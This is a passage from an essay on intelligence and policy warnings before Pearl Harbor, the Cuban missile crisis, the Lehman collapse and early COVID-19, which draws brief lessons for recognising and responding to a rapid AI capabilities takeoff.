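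Meanwhile, at 7:02, two privates at a radar station in the north of Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor is, saw an exceptionally large echo more than 130 miles out. Their shift had ended at seven, but they had kept the set running for practice. They telephoned the information centre, where a lieutenant with almost no experience of the job told them not to worry about it. He had reason to believe that a flight of American B-17 bombers was due from California, which lay in roughly the same direction as the echo. The bombers did arrive, in the middle of the attack. The Navy knew about the submarine and the Army knew about the echo, but neither told the other before the first bombs fell at 7:55.

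### How the signals got lost

In 1941 the six signals arrived over more than ten weeks, on different desks, among a mass of reports about the war in Europe and other possible Japanese moves. They are hard to miss once those other reports are removed. In a 1965 essay comparing Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis, Wohlstetter likened people who look back at the signals to a reader who starts a detective story on the last page. She noticed that when people later retold what happened, they forgot the noise of the other reports first.

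Hindsight can also make noise look like a signal. Johnson tells of a naval reservist in San Francisco who plotted unexplained radio bearings in the northern Pacific in November 1941. After the attack he became convinced that they came from the Japanese carriers, and John Toland used his story in a 1982 book accusing Roosevelt of having known about the attack in advance. When Navy specialists questioned the reservist, they found that he had no technical grounds for thinking the transmissions were even Japanese, and that as far as anyone in his office knew, they could have come from a freighter.

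Expectations influenced which signals people noticed. Washington expected Japan to strike south, and Japan did, attacking Malaya, the Philippines and Hong Kong within hours of Pearl Harbor. Much of the noise was therefore accurate evidence of these other attacks. Each report of a convoy off Indochina supported Washington's theory, which was harder to abandon than a false one because it was correct, though incomplete.

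Some officers had imagined a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in detail, so the National WWII Museum isn't quite right to blame a failure to imagine that such an attack on a well-defended base was realistic. In March 1941 the commanders of the Army and Navy aircraft in Hawaii wrote that a fast Japanese raiding force might arrive without any warning from intelligence. Yet none of the last estimates before the attack listed Pearl Harbor as a target, according to Wohlstetter's findings as quoted in the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*.

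The CIA officer A. R. Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor*, put more weight on prejudice. Many Americans believed that the Japanese could only copy Western weapons and saw too poorly to fly or bomb well, although foreign observers in China had been reporting otherwise. He also recalled a professor with no access to secrets who told an audience on 5 December that Japan would probably attack that weekend and that the attack would include a diversionary raid on Hawaii. But that same weekend a panel of well-known officials, journalists and area experts agreed that there was little or no chance of the United States becoming involved in a Pacific war, and nobody could yet know which forecast to believe.

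Earlier false alarms had weakened the response. Hawaii had gone on alert in June 1940, July 1941 and October 1941, and no attack had followed. Alerts interrupted training and tired the crews. In Roulston and Smith's model of weather warnings, people are assumed to comply less when more warnings are false, and Kimmel's reaction to the submarine report fits that assumption. Israel had a similar experience in 1973. It partly mobilised in May, when Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, and no attack came. In October it mobilised too late to meet the attack by Egypt and Syria.

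Because MAGIC was so valuable, very few people could see it. A single officer delivered the last long message around Washington by night, with his wife driving. Recipients had a few minutes to read each batch and could not keep copies to compare with later ones. Wohlstetter found that each assumed the others would interpret the messages in the same way. Johnson names only one man in Army intelligence, Colonel Rufus Bratton, who seems to have been trying to combine the different sources on the Far East. After a security scare in the spring of 1941, Kimmel received only vague summaries. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) found that he in turn did not tell Short about the missing carriers, although Short's forces were responsible for defending the fleet in harbour.

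Bratton came closest to raising the alarm. On the morning of 7 December he read that Japan's ambassador had instructions to deliver a final message at exactly 1 p.m. Washington time, or 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii, and he suspected an attack on an American base. Marshall was out riding, and he read the messages and wrote a new warning only later that morning. The Army's radio link to Hawaii was down, so the warning went by commercial telegraph and reached Short after the attack.

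Even the word "alert" had different meanings. In Short's system, Alert No. 1 meant precautions against sabotage and No. 3 meant readiness for an all-out attack. The Navy numbered its conditions in the opposite order, with Condition 1 as full readiness. On a sabotage alert, Short's men parked their aircraft close together to guard them easily, which made the aircraft better targets from the air. The fighters needed four hours' notice to fly, and much of the anti-aircraft ammunition was some distance from the guns. Officers in Washington who read that Hawaii was on alert could suppose that it was ready for an air raid. Short also wrongly believed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, and Kimmel wrongly believed that the Army's radar was in full operation.

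Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, thought the blunder was ordinary. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted in SKMurphy (2018), he wrote that few governments had ever been more expectant, but that this one had expected the wrong thing. He described planners as reasoning in a circle. A possibility they have not studied looks strange to them, so they assume it is improbable and see no reason to study it.

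Schelling's foreword also covers people who read the signals correctly. He wrote that individuals cannot rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late. He included among the causes of surprise a watchman who expects to be scolded for waking a superior. This is the fear of looking foolish that Yudkowsky saw in the smoke experiment.

### How much the evidence could support

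Levite (1987), in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise*, and Kahn (1991), in *The Intelligence Failures of Pearl Harbor*, later argued that good signals had been scarce. On this view, the Navy had needed better information more than better judgement. No message that the Americans had decoded before the attack mentioned a raid on Pearl Harbor. The Japanese government had not told its ambassadors about the raid, and the Americans did not break the main Japanese naval code, JN-25, until early 1942. Before the Battle of Midway in June 1942, the codebreakers could read parts of JN-25, and the US fleet was waiting when the Japanese carriers arrived.

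Wohlstetter had conceded some of this, writing that no person or agency ever held all the signals at one time, and that officials knew neither the hour of the attack nor how much risk Japan would accept. Expectations may also have made the good signals scarcer than necessary. Layton complained in his memoirs that the Navy had diverted its Hawaiian codebreakers, reputedly its best, from JN-25 to an admirals' code that never yielded much. Johnson sides with Wohlstetter and thinks that rigorous analysis of every source should have put even a complacent commander on guard. Levite and Kahn seem right that nobody could have predicted the raid from the evidence in hand, but commanders can take precautions against attacks they cannot predict.

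Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, quantify the difference. They asked what a Navy analyst should have concluded from the carriers' radio silence after 26 November, starting from beliefs reconstructed from documents of the time. The analyst would have started with an 85.5% chance that the carriers' next target was Manila Bay in the Philippines and a 9.5% chance that it was Oahu, each split evenly between immediate and delayed orders. They put the probability of hearing nothing for half a day at 0.8 if the carriers were in home waters or the open ocean, and at 0.5 if they were near the Philippines.

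Bayes' rule says to multiply the probability of each possibility by how likely it made the evidence, and then to rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. One simplified step, with rounded figures and without the less likely targets, looks like this:

| Where the carriers are | Before | Chance of silence | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open ocean, bound for Oahu | 5% | 0.8 | 4.0% | 6% |
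| Near the Philippines, bound for Manila | 45% | 0.5 | 22.5% | 34% |
| At home, with Manila as a later target | 45% | 0.8 | 36.0% | 54% |
| At home, with Oahu as a later target | 5% | 0.8 | 4.0% | 6% |

Half a day of silence raises the probability that the carriers are on their way to Oahu from 5% to 6%. It adds many more percentage points to the innocent explanation, that they are still at home. Silence is equally likely in port and in mid-ocean, so it doesn't help distinguish between the two. Even if enough silence ruled out an immediate attack on Manila, the probability that the carriers were bound for Oahu would rise only to 5/(5 + 45 + 5), or about 9%. Naval intelligence was therefore reasonable to think that the carriers were probably at home, but it was wrong to report this as a fact.

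In the full model, which tracks the fleet's possible positions across a map of the Pacific, the chance of an attack on Oahu within four days was only about half a percent on 5 December. Yet Blum and Paté-Cornell calculated that the analyst should have warned of an attack on 2 December, when the probability was too small to show on their graph. They had set the cost of an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the cost of a successful surprise attack, so under the rule p > C/L, any probability above 0.001% justified a warning.

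They admit that they based these costs only on their own sense of history. If an alert had cost a hundredth as much as the attack, the rule would have required a probability of 1%, and the 0.5% of 5 December would have been too low to justify one. The model also assumes that the crisis is certain to come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. It therefore leaves out the harm that earlier alarms had done in Hawaii. The model also can't show that the starting beliefs were wrong. Still, the calculation shows that the commanders could have had good reason to prepare even if Levite and Kahn are right about the evidence.

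### What moves a commander

Leaders seldom act on a chance of half a percent. Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, argues in a 2013 book that general warnings rarely move them, and that preventing an attack requires both specific tactical warning and leaders who are willing to listen. Two reviewers in Strategic Studies Quarterly emphasise different parts of this argument. One, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, emphasises leaders' willingness to listen and reads Dahl as saying that the information was available before Pearl Harbor. The other emphasises that tactical intelligence was missing.

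Before the Battle of Midway, the United States had a specific warning and commanders who acted on it. In May 1942 codebreakers under Joseph Rochefort learned that Japan was planning to attack a place it called AF. To check that AF was Midway, they had the base there report by unencrypted radio that its water plant had failed. Soon afterwards they read a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Kimmel's successor, Chester Nimitz, positioned his carriers to ambush the attackers and sank four Japanese carriers. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway Five Intelligence Takeaways for Today* (2025) gives much of the credit to commanders who understood the warnings and acted on them.

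Nimitz, however, had taken over a fleet wrecked at Pearl Harbor, so he hardly needed convincing that Japanese carriers might appear where nobody expected them. People facing the first danger of its kind have no such experience to learn from. Specific warnings also tend to arrive late: the most specific signals in Hawaii, the submarine and the radar echo, came only about an hour before the attack.

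Dahl found the same problem with terrorism, where warnings were often vague or contradictory. His first reviewer points out that these warnings went largely to law enforcement officials, who need a case that will stand up in court and often set ambiguous information aside. Military commanders are more used to acting on such information. Whether anyone acts on ambiguous evidence of a takeoff may therefore depend on which kind of official receives it.

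The political scientist Richard Betts doubted that any reform could eliminate such failures, arguing in a 1978 article that most remedies for one error make another more likely. A more sensitive warning system, for instance, gives more false alarms. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate, people soon discount what that person says because objecting is the job. The secrecy around MAGIC involved the same difficulty, since telling Kimmel and Short more would have helped them but risked a leak that could have led Japan to change its codes.

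The CIA's reviewer was more hopeful and thought that postwar reforms had substantially removed many of the weaknesses Wohlstetter described. Midway supports a more modest reply to Betts, that failures can become rarer even if some are inevitable. Much the same organisation did far better there, only six months after Pearl Harbor.

Wohlstetter ended her book by saying that plans must work without certainty, and Betts later concluded that governments should choose policies that can survive a surprise. In Hawaii, Kimmel had too few long-range aircraft to search in every direction for weeks. But Short could have dispersed his planes and kept ammunition beside the guns without believing that an attack was likely.

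### When nobody chooses the date

Japan chose the date of its attack and tried to hide it, so American analysts faced deliberate deception. They also had to predict a decision that Tokyo could still reverse, since the fleet had orders to turn back if negotiations succeeded. AI companies keep secrets and can change their plans too. But a takeoff would have no fixed hour to conceal, and outsiders with access to the systems could repeat their measurements every month.

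The attack, however, ended the ambiguity within minutes. Kimmel no longer needed confirmation of the submarine, and on 8 December Congress declared war with one dissenting vote. People who had waited for certainty were too late to protect the battleships, but they all became certain at the same time, and the country could still fight. The attack also showed investigators which signals had mattered. If AI capabilities keep rising without a comparable event, officials may go from thinking it is too early to act to finding it is too late, without ever all agreeing that it is time to act.

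Warnings about AI would also be harder to judge. In 1941, decoded messages had suggested that something would happen after 29 November, and by the following week anyone could see that Hawaii was still at peace. A warning that AI progress is becoming dangerous usually has no such date, so critics and supporters may disagree for years about whether it was a false alarm or just early.

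## Cuba in 1962 and Lehman Brothers in 2008: crises with a focal event

The attack on Pearl Harbor ended the argument about what the signals meant. In 1962, American officials used photographs to settle a similar argument about Cuba before anyone had launched a missile.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided in May or June 1962 to station nuclear missiles in Cuba, whose communist government the United States had tried to overthrow the year before. Ships with military cargo began to arrive in late July. An American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites on 14 October, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October.

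### Eleven weeks of ambiguous reports

By September, officials in Washington agreed that weapons were arriving in Cuba but disagreed about what kind. To an untrained observer at the roadside, surface-to-air missiles and medium-range ballistic missiles both looked like long objects under canvas. The surface-to-air missiles could shoot down aircraft over Cuba, and the Soviet Union had already sent or promised them to Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia. The ballistic missiles could carry nuclear warheads to Washington, and as far as the CIA knew, the Soviet Union had never stationed them abroad.

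Refugees were reporting missiles in Cuba before any had arrived. In *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, Richard Lehman (1962), a CIA officer with no connection to the bank, counted 211 reports of missile activity in the agency's files from before 1962, all false or mistaken. John McCone, the agency's director, later put the number of reports before the crisis at 3,500. The President's intelligence advisory board judged that 35 of them had pointed to the real deployment, while McCone thought eight had. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the national estimates, thought at most three should have given analysts pause, which is fewer than one in a thousand.

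Amy Zegart, who gave these figures in a Hoover Institution essay (2012), thinks the ratio was rather good. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials had 23 signals in two years, while the National Security Agency was intercepting some 200 million messages a day. She blames the way agencies scattered the signals they had, and thinks Wohlstetter's language of signals and noise has distracted people from this. But the Soviet Union also added to the noise. According to Clark (2021), its intelligence services passed accurate details of the deployment to exile groups that American analysts already distrusted, so that the truth would look like one more rumour.

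Senator Kenneth Keating, a Republican, also warned on 31 August that there might be rocket installations in Cuba, and said on 10 October that there were six missile bases there. He refused to give McCone any details. War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* notes that his partisanship made Kennedy's cabinet more inclined to dismiss the idea.

McCone had suspected since 10 August that the Soviet Union was putting ballistic missiles in Cuba. He reasoned that the Soviets knew they were behind in long-range missiles and could make up some of the difference by placing shorter-range ones near Florida. When a U-2 found surface-to-air missile sites on 29 August, most officials took them for routine Soviet aid to an ally. McCone asked what was worth such an expensive defence, and concluded that the sites were meant to keep American planes from seeing something else. He was on his honeymoon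 in France for most of September and pressed the point by cable.

McCone was right, but his colleagues had reasons to doubt him. He was a Republican in a Democratic administration, and in August he had proposed staging a fake attack on the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Fidel Castro. The historian Max Holland (2005) points out in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* that part of McCone's reasoning was also wrong. The Soviets intended the air defences to protect the missiles from bombing, and Khrushchev relied on camouflage to hide them. A colleague could therefore have found a real fault in McCone's argument and still been wrong about Cuba.

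On 19 September the intelligence agencies gave their joint view in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They thought the Soviet Union was trying to protect Castro. They judged that putting nuclear missiles in Cuba would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and that a submarine base was more likely. No agency dissented. They also expected a missile base to require conspicuously more Soviet personnel than the roughly 4,000 they believed were there. There were about 42,000, which American intelligence did not learn for another 25 years. The number of personnel was a sensible indicator, but the analysts did not know it had already passed the level that should have alarmed them.

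Kent defended the estimate in an article two years later, arguing that nobody could have predicted so irrational a decision. Smith (2007) notes in *The Perils of Analysis* that the article also pointed out many of the pitfalls new analysts now learn to avoid, and that Kent seems to have had most of today's preferred techniques in mind when his office wrote the estimate. Richard Lehman concluded that the agencies had misjudged how much risk Khrushchev would take and underrated the pace of the build-up, but that by 19 September no eyewitness report of a ballistic missile in Cuba had reached Washington.

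### Why nobody looked

A wrong forecast would have mattered less if the U-2 flights had continued as before. On 10 September, officials met at the White House to discuss the flights. One U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory on 30 August, another had just been lost over China, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, feared a third incident. The group replaced long flights across Cuba with four short ones, two of them over international waters. All four were to avoid the known surface-to-air missile sites, which defended the areas where the ballistic missiles were going.

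Bad weather then stretched the four flights over 26 days, because the areas still to be photographed were too cloudy on 20 of those days. The first recognisable equipment probably reached San Cristóbal, in the west, on about 17 September, so the gap delayed its discovery by about four weeks.

Meanwhile, CIA analysts had orders not to publish anything about missile bases until photographic interpreters had checked it. Few if any of the analysts knew that the new flight plan left out western Cuba. They kept asking for confirmation that no scheduled flight could provide, and the lack of it did not alarm their superiors.

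Two convoy sightings led to a U-2 flight over the San Cristóbal area. One observer saw a convoy with long canvas-covered loads in Havana on 12 September, and another saw one heading towards San Cristóbal on 17 September. The second report took ten days to arrive. Analysts noticed that the two reports matched, and in the first days of October they marked the area as a suspected missile site. McCone, back in Washington, had seen a map showing how much of Cuba had not been photographed for a month, and was arguing for more flights on principle. On 9 October Kennedy approved a single flight over the area. An Air Force colonel had put the chance of losing the plane at one in six. More bad weather delayed the flight until 14 October, when the pilot took 928 photographs in six minutes over ground that no U-2 had covered for 45 days.

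Holland thinks the discovery came only just in time. If it had come a week to ten days later, some of the missiles would already have been able to fire, and Kennedy's advisers would have had a much harder choice.

### The photographs and the September warnings

The now-famous photographs were hard for non-experts to interpret. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the President's brother, wrote in his memoir that he could see only what looked like a field cleared for a farm or the basement of a house, and that he had to take the experts' word for it. The interpreters could recognise the shapes because they knew what Soviet missile equipment looked like. In their *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* of 19 October, three technical intelligence bodies reported two launch sites near San Cristóbal, each with eight missiles and four launchers. The missiles had a range of 1,020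 nautical miles.

Those numbers did not determine whether the missiles were tolerable. The United States had its own nuclear missiles in Turkey, next to the Soviet Union, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the President's advisers on the first day that he saw the missiles in Cuba as more a domestic political problem than a military one. But Kennedy had already indicated in public that such missiles would be intolerable. On 4 September the White House said it had no evidence of offensive missiles in Cuba, and that if there were any, "the gravest issues would arise". On 11 September the Soviet Union replied that it had no need to put nuclear weapons in other countries. Kennedy repeated his warning on 13 September.

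Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, later recalled that the President had drawn the line where he thought the Soviets were not and would not be. Sorensen suggested that if Kennedy had known forty missiles were on their way, he might have announced that he would never tolerate a hundred. On 16 October, in a meeting he secretly recorded, Kennedy said that he should have said the month before that he didn't care. Since he had said the opposite, doing nothing would now invite further challenges.

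The warnings came too late to deter Khrushchev, whose ships had already sailed, but they established in advance how officials would interpret the photographs. Without them, officials might have spent October debating whether missiles in Cuba were worse than missiles in Turkey. The commitment worked because it was easy to recognise when someone had crossed the line. Much of the build-up was harder to classify. *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, a CIA cable about the September estimate, described a middle ground of weapons that could be interpreted as either offensive or defensive. This included light bombers and short-range rockets, but not ballistic missiles that could reach Washington.

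But once the President had drawn the line publicly, any report of offensive weapons was politically explosive, and the heads of the intelligence agencies restricted who could see such reports. The staff who prepared the President's daily intelligence summary lost access to them. Richard Lehman thought, though he was far from certain, that without the restriction Kennedy might have heard of suspicious activity at San Cristóbal slightly more than a week earlier. Announcing a threshold for a dangerous technology will probably have a similar effect, because people with evidence that it has been crossed will have new reasons to be careful with that evidence.

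### Six days in private

Kennedy heard about the missiles on the morning of 16 October and told the public on the evening of 22 October. In between, the discovery was common knowledge only among a small group of advisers, which was enough for them to decide what to do before they had to convince everyone else.

The delay improved the decision. Zegart notes in her Hoover Institution essay that if Kennedy had chosen on the first day, he would have ordered an air strike, which could well have led to nuclear war. Tierney's *Pearl Harbor in Reverse* (2007) uses the recordings to trace how the group changed its mind. McCone and George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that bombing Cuba without warning would repeat what Japan did at Pearl Harbor. Robert Kennedy's memoir credits him with this argument, but he began as a hawk and came round to it later. Tierney thinks the comparison was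 enough by itself to rule out a strike without warning. That left the blockade, which stopped more weapons from arriving and gave Khrushchev time to back down.

The Wilson Quarterly's *Cuban Missile Crisis Legacies and Lessons* recalls that Kennedy, after describing the risks of a blockade in his broadcast, said that "the greatest danger of all would be to do nothing". The next day the Organization of American States backed him unanimously. When the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations would not admit that the missiles existed, the American ambassador displayed the photographs, which, according to Commentary, silenced the doubters.

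Roberta Wohlstetter (1965), in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, compared the weeks before the two crises and found the same misjudgement in both. American analysts underestimated how much risk Japan would take in 1941 and Khrushchev would take in 1962, and both adversaries underestimated how strongly the United States would respond. Better intelligence officers would not have solved the problem, because the expectations behind the September 1962 estimate were reasonable. In a passage that SKMurphy reproduces, she wrote that "the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision". Governments should therefore prepare a range of responses, so that they can match their actions to how much they know.

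The events of October 1962 support her. Officials who only half believed the reports from San Cristóbal could order one flight. It carried some risk, but it was a much smaller step than a blockade, and it produced the evidence that justified the blockade. Kennedy's officials also knew roughly where to look, whereas Kimmel in 1941 had too few patrol planes to search the whole ocean. And a missile site takes weeks to build and cannot be moved out of sight overnight.

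### From frozen funds to a failed bank

Several events in the financial crisis of 2007–08 could plausibly have served as a trigger before one did. American house prices began to fall in 2006, and borrowers with poor credit were defaulting on their mortgages. Banks had bundled these loans into securities and sold them around the world, so nobody knew which institutions would bear the losses. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the damage seemed likely to be contained. On 7 August the Fed still named inflation as its main concern.

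Two days later the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds that held such securities, saying that trading had dried up so completely that it could no longer value the securities fairly. Banks became reluctant to lend to one another, and the European Central Bank lent them about €95 billion that day. Many historians of the crisis start from this date. The freeze alarmed specialists, but most voters and legislators didn't notice it. The funds were small and obscure, and central banks had a standard remedy for a shortage of cash.

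In March 2008 lenders withdrew funding from Bear Stearns, the fifth-largest American investment bank, and its cash reserves fell from about $18 billion to $2 billion in four days. The Fed used a power it had rarely used since the 1930s, to lend to firms other than ordinary banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and helped JPMorgan Chase buy the company. Markets recovered, and in May Henry Paulson, the treasury secretary, said the worst was probably over.

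The competent rescue lowered the pressure for larger measures, as often happens in a creeping crisis. But in April, Treasury staff wrote a plan called "Break the Glass", under which the government would buy up to $500 billion of mortgage assets. They did not submit it, because they thought Congress would refuse such powers without an obvious emergency. In Kingdon's terms, they had a policy ready and were waiting for a policy window.

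Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. It had $639 billion in assets, and its bankruptcy was the largest in American history. The next day the Fed lent $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed huge amounts of mortgage debt. The same day a money-market fund called Reserve Primary, which held Lehman's debt, announced that its shares were worth 97 cents. Savers had treated such shares as cash, worth exactly a dollar, and they began to pull their money out of similar funds. Companies that borrowed from those funds to pay wages and suppliers now faced a shortage of money too.

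Bernanke and Paulson said that the Fed had no legal power to rescue Lehman because the bank lacked enough sound collateral for a loan. The economist Laurence Ball argued in 2018, after examining the records, that the collateral was sufficient and that politics had influenced the decision more than the law had. If Ball is right, the government could have prevented the bankruptcy that convinced Congress, and doing so might have prolonged the quiet period that followed Bear Stearns.

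Even Lehman's collapse did not convince everyone. On 18 September Paulson and Bernanke told congressional leaders that the financial system could collapse within days, and on 20 September the Treasury asked for $700 billion in a three-page proposal. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected the resulting bill by 228 votes to 205. Many members had heard from constituents who were furious about a rescue for bankers. The Dow Jones index of share prices fell 778 points that day, its largest point drop up to that time. On 3 October the House passed a revised bill by 263 to 171, and President Bush signed it within hours.

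Share prices fell on the day of the vote, so even voters who had no interest in Lehman could see the consequences of refusing in their pension accounts. Another reason for the reversal was that the Senate had added tax breaks and higher insurance for bank deposits, which gave some members a different bill to vote for. The crisis had persuaded legislators to grant broad powers quickly, but Congress did not settle what to do with the money. The Treasury had asked for power to buy mortgage assets, and within two weeks it was buying shares in banks instead.

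The disorder at BNP Paribas preceded Lehman's bankruptcy by 403 days, and the law followed the bankruptcy by 18.

### A recession without a trigger

The wider economy was deteriorating at the same time, but no comparable event marked its decline. In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private body, dates recessions. It defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. On 1 December 2008, the committee announced that a recession had begun in December 2007.

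The committee deliberately waits until it can set a date that it won't have to change. Early figures would have been misleading. In the summer of 2008, the government estimated that output had grown in both of the first two quarters, but later revisions showed that it had shrunk in the first. Employment was falling, but slowly. Lehman had been bankrupt for eleven weeks when the committee made its announcement.

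Gradual evidence had led to some action before Lehman collapsed. In February 2008 Bush signed a stimulus law of about $150 billion, mostly in tax rebates. Enough politicians feared a recession to agree on a familiar and popular remedy without waiting for proof that a recession had started. This shows that governments can act without a focal event, although the sum was small compared with what Congress approved after the collapse.

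Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed a faster test in 2019. She wanted the government to send people money automatically at the start of a recession, without waiting for Congress to agree that there was one. Her rule uses the unemployment rate, which appears monthly and undergoes little revision. Let U be its average over the latest three months. The rule signals a recession when

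U − (lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months) ≥ 0.50 percentage points.

Averaging over three months removes some of the random movement in the monthly figures. Comparing with the recent low instead of a fixed level accounts for differences in normal unemployment between decades. In the past, half a point was large enough to exclude most harmless fluctuations and small enough to catch recessions early.

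On today's figures, unemployment averaged 4.97% from December 2007 to February 2008 (5.0%, 5.0% and 4.9%). That was 0.53 percentage points above the previous year's lowest three-month average of 4.43%, so the rule would have signaled in February 2008, before the rescue of Bear Stearns and about nine months before the committee's announcement. The figures as first published would have delayed the signal by a month or two. That is still a good result for a formula anyone can check, though Sahm chose it knowing how past recessions had looked.

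The first serious test after the pandemic came in July 2024, when unemployment rose to 4.3%. This took the three-month average to 4.13%, again 0.53 points above its low, which this time was 3.60%. Share prices fell sharply around the world over the next few days, partly because of a rise in Japanese interest rates. But Sahm herself said that the United States was probably not in recession. In past recessions unemployment had risen mainly because employers cut jobs, but much of the 2024 rise came from immigrants and others who had started to look for work. Such an increase in job seekers can raise the unemployment rate even while employment is rising.

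Other economists took the signal more seriously. Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez combined unemployment with job vacancies, which were falling, and put the probability of a recession at 40%. The Fed cut interest rates by half a point in September, twice its usual step. Output kept growing, and the Sahm indicator soon fell below its threshold. The signal looks like a false alarm about recession, but it may have been a sound reason to worry about the labour market, and the rate cut may have helped to prevent something worse. We can't tell from what happened next, because the rate cut could have changed it.

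Congress had never adopted Sahm's proposal for automatic payments, whose first round would have been 0.7% of national output, or roughly $200 billion in 2024. A legislature that binds itself to a number has to accept spending that much whenever there is a false alarm. If it lets experts overrule the number, it brings back the argument that the rule was meant to avoid. Sahm, who had designed the rule and was best placed to interpret the 2024 reading, advised against taking it literally.

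### What the photographs and the bankruptcy had in common

The missile photographs of 14 October 1962 and Lehman's bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 each focused debate on a single event. Before then, a sceptic could dispute any one of thousands of reports of missiles in Cuba, and anyone could treat each troubled fund as a separate misfortune. People still disagreed about the remedy afterwards.

Specialists could also quantify what the event meant. Missiles with a range of 1,020 nautical miles could reach Washington from Cuba. A money-market share at 97 cents meant that savings people thought were safe had lost value. Precision alone doesn't explain the difference, because the unemployment rate in early 2008 was just as exact. But there was no agreement at the time on what a rise of half a point meant. Kennedy had said what ballistic missiles in Cuba would mean six weeks before he learned of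 them, and everyone already understood that 97 cents on the dollar was a loss.

In both crises, decision-makers had little time and could estimate how much. Analysts judged how many days the missile crews in Cuba needed before they could fire. Bankers and officials spent the weekend before Lehman's bankruptcy trying to reach a deal before Asian markets opened. A recession has no such deadline, and each month of delay in responding makes it somewhat worse, so it is easy to wait for another set of figures.

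Finally, in both crises someone had the power to act. Kennedy could order a blockade on his own authority. The Fed could lend to AIG overnight, and Congress could pass a law once its members were frightened enough. The recession committee, by contrast, could only announce a date. McCone in August 1962 and the Treasury's planners in April 2008 had good arguments, and the planners also had a written plan, but neither could commit the government alone.

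The photographs showed a danger before it had done any harm, while Lehman's bankruptcy was itself part of the harm, and millions of people lost their jobs even though Congress acted within three weeks. This difference matters a great deal for a takeoff. Kennedy could wait for his photographs because his experts understood how a missile site develops and could tell whether one was finished. No one can yet look at an AI system and say how many weeks remain before it is too late to intervene.

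## COVID-19, December 2019 to March 2020: early reports and late decisions

Governments had agreed on an alarm for epidemics before COVID-19 appeared. They had none for missiles in Cuba or a failing investment bank, so the events themselves had to serve as one. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind nearly every country, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of experts. He declared one for the new coronavirus on 30 January 2020, when countries outside China had found about a hundred cases, but most governments took forceful measures only in March.

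### Ten weeks of reports

On 30 December 2019 the health commission of Wuhan, a Chinese city of 11 million people, sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause linked to a seafood market. The notices spread online that evening. Within a day ProMED, a service where specialists share outbreak reports, had posted translated news stories about them. ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) reported 27 patients, seven of them critically ill. A moderator who had worked on SARS, a related disease that killed nearly 800 people in 2002–03, added that the online discussion was "very reminiscent" of the first rumours about SARS.

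WHO learned of the outbreak in three ways on 31 December, according to *COVID-19* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's report on an inquiry that WHO's member states had requested. WHO's China office saw a public bulletin from Wuhan, its monitoring software picked up the ProMED post, and Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask for more information. On 5 January WHO alerted every member government.

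Specialists lacked evidence about how the disease spread, and Chinese officials were slow to provide it. Scientists in Wuhan had sequenced almost the entire genome of the virus by 2 January, but no sequence became public until 11 January. On 3 January, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor, for spreading "false rumours". On 11 January, an expert sent to Wuhan by Beijing said the spread was "controlled", according to *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*.

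Two days later Thailand reported the first case outside China, in a traveller from Wuhan. On 14 January WHO passed on a preliminary Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" that the virus spread between people, but it also told reporters that day that limited spread was certainly possible. The Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response* records that, in a closed conference call on the same date, Chinese health officials warned of a major public health event. On 20 January Chinese experts confirmed on national television that people were infecting one another and that health workers had caught the disease.

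WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January. It had reports of 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths in China, and a preliminary estimate that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others. An outbreak grows when that figure is above 1. China locked down Wuhan on the second day of the meeting, but the committee's 15 members were "equally divided" on whether the outbreak was an international emergency (WHO, 2020), and WHO did not declare one for another week. The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably already met the criteria on 22 January.

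The committee met again on 30 January and recommended declaring an emergency, advising that it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries found cases early, isolated patients and traced their contacts. On 4 February WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told governments that they had a window of opportunity because there were only 176 cases outside China. On 24 February a joint mission of Chinese and foreign experts warned that much of the world was not yet ready, "in mindset and materially", to do what China had done.

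Italy locked down towns in the north in late February and the whole country on 10 March, the first national lockdown in Europe. WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. The United States declared a national emergency on 13 March and Spain declared a state of alarm on 14 March. France locked down on 17 March, and Britain on 23 March.

The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". It admitted that it had the benefit of hindsight, but the committee had already said on 30 January that countries could still stop the virus. Some evidence supports the committee's view. A summary published with a genetic study in *Science* reports that vigorous public health work extinguished early outbreaks in Germany and on the American west coast before travellers brought the virus in again.

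### Why the official alarm did not force a decision

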